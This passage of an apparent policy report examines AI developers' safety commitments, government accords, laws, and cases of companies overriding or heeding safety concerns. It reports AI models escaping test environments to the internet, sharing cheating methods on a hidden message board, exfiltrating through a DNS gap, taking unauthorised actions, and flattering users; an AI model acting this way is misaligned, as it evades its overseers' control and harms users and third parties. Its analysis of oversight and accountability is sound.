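The changelog in Anthropic's policy supports part of this complaint. It lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before developing models at the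 level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand insider threats from sophisticated employees. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave plausible reasons for each of these changes. For example, it argued that the main biological danger at that level came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. Some revisions made the rules stricter, such as the new powers for the trust. But when a company relaxes a rule after learning how burdensome it is, even for good reasons, outsiders have little basis for relying on its next rule.

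Williams and Freund defend the February revision, although they disliked it at first. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time: stop and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause while arguing that the added risk was small, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third because an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. Anthropic also left its existing protections in place.

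Their argument is convincing about honesty, but less so about safety. They concede that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a famous pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A Risk Report that finds the danger too high but justifies the release anyway will cause less alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new disclosures.

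If competition prevents restraint, Anthropic should campaign for rules that bind every company, and in March 2026 Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Anthropic has done more since. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. However, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October weaker than the main one already there.

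At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could be extended in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay is evidence that the company can still choose caution after dropping its pledge, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, the situation the pledge was supposed to settle in advance.

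### The White House accord

News reports and commentary use two names for the accord of 29 September 2026, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, signatories and four points are the same under both, so the names almost certainly refer to one agreement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

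The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which is why the White House lists SpaceX in its later statements. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control:

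- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm assesses independently whether the controls work.
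- **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The arrangement resembles how banks and other large companies manage financial risk. It would be an improvement for any developer that lacked one of the layers, and the part about break-ins responds to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. But none of the four layers sets a limit on acceptable risk or requires a company to hold back a model that exceeds one. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed without checking whether the design is good enough.

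Trump's "morally binding" accord states no penalty for ignoring it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Those present disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The accord's text is consistent with that view, since it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

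The original accord contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
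| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors review whether it is keeping the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask Meta or xAI to name its auditor. But the promises are limited. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards must be in place, and each company will set its own internal standards.

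The government has not been very open either. It finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a company reports that its model has passed, customers cannot tell how demanding the test was.

### Who audits the auditors

Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, is among the accord's most favourable reviewers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

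One gap in the accord, which Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*, is that it does not define who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' own work.

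Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, makes a similar request and says openly that standards would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Their interest is a reason for caution about the particular accreditation they recommend. It does not weaken the objection, because the chemical industry's outside audits had no visible effect on emissions or accidents, and those auditors at least had a common code.

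Developers could close part of the gap themselves. Anthropic's current policy already defines independence for the reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the people involved must have no close personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and the reviewer should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they keep confidential details secret. If all six signatories adopted these terms for their auditors, the third layer of the accord would be much stronger. Anthropic requires them only for its own reviews, and the yearly audit of its compliance with the policy covers procedures, not results.

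### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. It would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. He wrote that the industry would probably provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract leading specialists and pay for large amounts of computing.

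On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". Two weeks later, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could become a first step towards such a body.

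A shared tester could hold rival developers to the same strict test, which no single company's policy can do. A developer is more willing to accept such a test if its rivals have to take it too, and it can learn from the results whether they are keeping to the agreement. Specialists paid from a common fund would also depend less on any one developer than an auditor hired by that developer would.

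Smaller companies fear what the largest would do with this power. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who writes them and whose interests they protect. The concern is reasonable, although Cohere has interests of its own and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. Google could easily afford tests that cost $20 million per model, but they could ruin a small competitor. Agreements between rivals to slow down together are also suspect under American antitrust law, whatever the companies' reasons.

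Senator Bernie Sanders, objecting from the other side, does not trust technology leaders to keep their promises and wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. The answer to both critics depends on legal backing like FINRA's, which the companies cannot create by themselves. If membership in an AI body were voluntary, a developer that failed its test could resign. With compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, the body could stop a developer from releasing an untested model, and the supervisor could stop the largest members from writing rules against the smallest.

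OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons that no private company can replicate. A privately run tester would have to get these from the government to judge the most serious risks.

### How law can turn a promise into a duty

Williams and Freund observe that the voluntary frameworks companies began publishing in 2023 became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Legislators found it easier to require what leading companies were already doing. This is one of the better arguments for early self-regulation, since legislators may still be able to base a law on a company's policy even if the company later drops it.

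California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, a shorter deadline than SB 53's.

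California law holds a developer to its current framework but lets it change that framework if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for biological dangers for six weeks. Releasing a model after two weeks of testing would break the law, unless the company had first shortened the period in its framework and published the change and its reasons on time. The new framework would still have to cover everything the statute lists.

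A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its broader ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, and says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. This is reasonable because a policy written for lawyers tends to become cautious and long. But a customer who reads the Responsible Scaling Policy cannot assume that it is the text a state will enforce.

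The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Otherwise they must reduce the risk, and if necessary restrict the model or keep it off the market. This is close to a pause pledge, but companies must also give their frameworks to a regulator, the AI Office, which can challenge them. A company that refuses to sign must still assess and reduce the most serious risks under the AI Act.

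In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its promises even where there is no AI law, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC could bring a similar case against an AI company that advertised a safety test it never ran or falsely described an auditor as independent.

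In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that a company has been found to have done anything wrong.

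The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims gives customers a small, indirect role. If a company advertises safety because customers ask for it, the FTC can hold the company to those claims. A company that makes no claims is harder to accuse of deception, so the ban on deception can encourage vague wording. The ban also does not prevent a company from openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

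Congress could set minimum standards that companies cannot rewrite, but it has not done so. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three main proposals that members had put forward by early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

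### What a company can still leave or rewrite alone

These arrangements differ most in what a developer could do tomorrow without anyone else's consent.

| Arrangement | Can one company change or leave it alone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Its own safety framework | Yes | Public criticism and its own board. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect |
| White House accord | Yes | The displeasure of the administration and the other signatories |
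| Proposed standards body | Probably, unless Congress makes membership compulsory | Loss of reputation |
| Framework required by California or New York | It can rewrite the framework but must have one | A duty to publish changes and reasons, and penalties for breaking the current version |
| EU Code of Practice | It can leave the code but not the AI Act | The European Commission's power to impose fines |
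| Ban on deceptive claims | No | The FTC, though only for claims the company chooses to make |

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger internal check than a decision by the chief executive alone, but the trust has no veto, and the board approved the end of the pause pledge. A developer could avoid the European rules by not offering a model there, but it would lose one of the world's largest markets.

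The mandatory American rules are mostly about honesty. They require a developer to publish its standards, report serious incidents and tell the truth about what it does. A developer that openly lowers its standards and then meets the lower ones will usually not have broken these rules.

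## Cases where companies overrode safety concerns, and cases where they held back

Most company rules leave the final judgement to the developer, so it matters what developers have done when caution was against their interests. Several cases from 2023 to 2026 are detailed enough to examine, but some of the facts are more certain than others. Companies have admitted some of them, and internal documents or the products' own output prove others. The rest depend on claims by plaintiffs and unnamed employees.

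### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the mistake. The company trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Before the launch, the new version did well on automated tests and a small group of trial users liked it, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model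 before release did say that this one "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users had liked it. It has not named the person who made the decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let this kind of behaviour block future releases, even when the measurements look good.

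This is a mild case of overriding safety concerns, because the testers were uneasy about the model's tone and none of them is known to have warned of danger. It is more revealing about customers, whose approval helped cause the problem, first as a training signal and then as the reason for the launch, before their complaints helped end it.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyers told Time that OpenAI had tested the model for a week instead of months.

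The claim about rushed testing has some support outside the lawsuit. In July 2024 a company representative acknowledged to the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed its safety review into a week, although a spokeswoman said the launch "didn't cut corners". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." However, the tests that the Post described were meant to detect catastrophic dangers, so more time for them would not necessarily have revealed how the model behaves over months of conversation with a distressed teenager.

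In October 2025, the parents amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. Shortly before GPT-4o's release, the company changed them so that the chatbot would stay in the conversation but must not encourage or enable self-harm. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended claims, the family's side says that OpenAI weakened its suicide safeguards twice to increase engagement. The parents also allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline and never stopped it.

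The change to the guidelines is documented, but the motive is only alleged. OpenAI could have had a better reason, since a flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reported that OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the case but said it continually refines its systems to protect users. In a court filing that November, the company denied responsibility, arguing that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI had conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a month after that it introduced parental controls. No judge had ordered it to, which suggests that the publicity around a lawsuit can change a company's behavior well before a verdict.

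### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

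Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and conflicted with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of departments that had approved the document. Within two weeks, a US senator had opened an inquiry and 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety. Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

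What senior managers knew is less certain. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. The state alleges that safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors and that Mark Zuckerberg resisted stricter controls. Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively.

### Grok's images of real people

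At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear or very little clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nobody seriously disputes that this happened on a large scale, because anyone could see the images.

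The evidence about what xAI knew beforehand is weaker. CNN reported, partly from an unnamed source, that Elon Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok and that three people who worked on its safety had left in the preceding weeks. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool, but it also made the tool a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. Reuters journalists then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55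 requests.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team responsible.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, from about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to getting the 20 percent it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise is documented, but OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power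 the team received, so the size of the shortfall depends on anonymous accounts.

That summer Altman described the commitment differently, as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units later. The original promise would give long-term research 20 units. The later version could require 200, but OpenAI could count routine work towards it, such as watching its own products for misuse. OpenAI could then use ten times as much computing power for safety and still neglect the research it had promised to support. Outsiders cannot check either version without accounts that show what OpenAI counts as safety work.

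### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI decided to pause some training in August 2026 after long failing to notice what its own models were doing. In May and June, models taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and shared ways to cheat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). They eventually got onto the internet. Staff found the breach and cleaned up the system, but the models got out again two days later. OpenAI learned of the second escape only in July, when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

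OpenAI then halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and let them resume one by one. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking ability under its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

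The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI says it will not bill to customers (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). If the system flags a serious problem, staff must pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which this reasoning did not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

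OpenAI paused without any assurance that its closest rival would slow down too, which is not what one would expect in a simple race. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. But carrying on had also become risky for OpenAI, because fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told it that it might have broken the law, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Two weeks is also a short pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

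According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic revealed at the start of September that it had also slowed down, pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

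### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent given the task of searching a stored copy of the web in an OpenAI training exercise reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Its messages got out through a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

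OpenAI's own monitoring caught the problem this time, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Chinese television reporter 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours, far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed its staff in August. Part of the reason is that the kill switch failed, as the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

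OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones but responded more broadly. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Four days after announcing it, OpenAI released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). The release was consistent with the pause, which covered models in development and not products on sale, so OpenAI did not have to give up current revenue as it would have by withdrawing a product. In the same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured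 safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues, but acknowledged that safety cases as rigorous as aviation's remain an aspiration.

### Two models with deliberate limits

Anthropic restricted a model because of its own testing, before any public accident had forced it to. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of selling the model to everyone, it gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic says this restriction went beyond what its safety framework required.

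The decision cost Anthropic some sales, but the company could still charge the selected organisations, which included some of the world's largest buyers of AI, and the announcement advertised how capable the model was. A restriction also works only if it keeps other users out, and Bloomberg reported later that month that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating.

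Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra in August may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had responded to the same concern four months earlier by restricting who could use a finished model, which is a different measure from slowing its development.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

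Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Few developers have quantified what they gave up for a precaution. The method also suits a company that lets customers download its models, as Moonshot did with this one in November. Customers can remove a refusal to help with hacking fairly cheaply, but they would have to teach the model any skills it never learned. Still, a model that scores 81 percent is a much better hacking tool than its predecessor, and Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies.

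### What employees can and cannot do

Employees appear in nearly all of these cases because they usually see a problem first. They can raise it with managers, tell outsiders or leave. OpenAI's testers raised doubts about GPT-4o, and the company launched it anyway. Leike resigned without a public commitment from OpenAI to supply the missing computing power, and the commitment it made afterwards was vaguer.

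Collective action seems to have achieved more. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter. The timing fits, but the letter, the break-in and the threat of legal action came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

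Resignations also put pressure on a company that depends on scarce specialists. By August OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. But each departure also removes someone who might have objected the next time.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had let examine its records. All three say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak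 wrote that a manager cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for her work and the IT department had failed to cut it off.

OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers published a letter and that OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo. In the memo, a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations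 and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI admits the dismissals, but the reasons are disputed, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

OpenAI has kept its ties with METR, although Balesni feared it would use the affair to cut them. In November, OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The three researchers also warned that colleagues will now be more reluctant to speak, which is much harder to test because it concerns conversations that never take place.

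California's SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate when employees who work on the gravest risks report a serious danger to the authorities or to a responsible person within the company. The law does not protect them if they tell an outside research group, which is roughly what Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs for.

### Why nobody can work out a rate from these cases

The five cases of poor conduct and five of restraint do not show how often AI companies behave well, because whether a case becomes known has little to do with how common such cases are. Journalists can trace a harmful release through victims, screenshots and court files, but they have no such evidence when a manager quietly postpones a launch.

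Suppose developers face 50 decisions in which safety and speed conflict, and they hold back in 40 and press ahead in 10. If the public hears about 8 of the 10 bad decisions and 4 of the 40 good ones, two-thirds of the 12 decisions it knows about will be bad, compared with a fifth of all 50.

The public record can also make companies look more cautious than they are. Companies announce their restraint, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all did, and have good reason to hide a reckless decision that harmed nobody. Some failures may be unknown even to the developer, since OpenAI learned of its models' second escape only because an outside company disclosed it. Calculating how often companies override safety concerns would require a list of all decisions to override or hold back, including the ones that ended well, and no regulator or auditor has one. Even with that list, the cases could not be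 weighted equally, because a two-week delay does not make up for exposing thousands of people to abuse.

### What prompted each correction

The cases are more useful for learning what makes companies change course. An unrepresentative sample matters less for that purpose, although corrections that followed public pressure are still the easiest to trace.

| Case | How certain the facts are | What prompted the correction | What the company did |
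|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Admitted | Users' reactions and internal monitoring after release | Restored the old version within days |
| Death of Adam Raine | Change of guidelines documented; motive and responsibility alleged | Lawsuit and publicity | Added parental controls |
| Meta's rules on children | Document confirmed; role of top managers alleged | Press, then politicians and state attorneys general | Removed the passages; promised new training |
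| Grok's images | Images documented; xAI's prior knowledge reported from an unnamed source | Public outcry, then regulators and governments | Restricted the tool, at first ineffectively |
| OpenAI's 20 percent promise | Promise documented; size of shortfall reported from unnamed sources | Staff resignations and press | Restated the promise more broadly; published no accounts |
| OpenAI's August pause | Admitted | Disclosure by Hugging Face, then internal testing of Astra | Paused some training for two weeks |
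| Anthropic's summer pause | Admitted | Incidents in testing, one of them found by a government institute | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Admitted | Internal monitoring | Paused most work on its top models for 11 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Company's account | Internal testing | Limited access to selected organisations |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Company's account, with test scores | Company's own decision before release; no outside trigger known | Removed training material on cyberattacks |

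Internal testing led to most of the decisions that prevented harm, while journalists, courts and regulators acted after people had already suffered. This supports the claim that developers are best placed to spot danger early, but it supports the case for outside access just as much, because OpenAI missed its models' second escape and a government tester found one of the problems at Anthropic.

Whether a company holds back also seems to depend on the type of harm. The cases of restraint all concern hacking or loss of control, which could expose the developer itself to break-ins, prosecution and government alarm. The most serious failures harmed teenagers and people in photographs, who had much less power over the company. The chemical industry's code showed a similar pattern, with fewer accidents but no drop in pollution.

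Cancelled subscriptions or lost contracts did not visibly prompt the correction in any of the ten cases. Users came closest with GPT-4o, when they complained about a product that had become worse for them and OpenAI responded within days. With Grok, xAI first responded by restricting the tool to paying users. Nolan describes the two leading developers as wary of slowing down so much that customers leave for a rival with a better model, which means customer pressure favours speed. Customers may still have had unrecorded influence, because a company that fears losing them can act before any of them leave.

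## Cases and studies of AI companies worsening inequality

Teenagers and people in photographs had little power over the companies whose chatbots harmed them, and many complaints that AI companies worsen inequality involve a similar imbalance. A company can worsen inequality by selling a product that works badly for some groups, by putting burdens on people with little means to resist, or by creating gains that go mainly to people who are already well off. The evidence is strongest for products that work badly for some groups, because researchers tested the same companies twice. It is weakest for jobs and pay, where AI is one influence among many.

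### Face analysis before and after public exposure

Several companies once sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2 percent of another. A program could therefore score well overall and still fail often on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They then tested software from Microsoft and IBM, along with Face++, a Chinese product, and named the companies when they published the results.

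All three programs made errors on fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, but on 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, which they published in 2019. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
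|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These scores are now out of date, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its tools for guessing gender. The comparison is still among the best tests of whether public exposure changes products, because it includes two companies that the first audit did not name, Amazon and Kairos. In August 2018 they were making about as many errors as the named companies had made in the first audit, which suggests that face analysis had not simply improved for everyone between the two tests. The Future of Life Institute's yearly grades have no such comparison.

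The test covers only five companies, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first round. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for.

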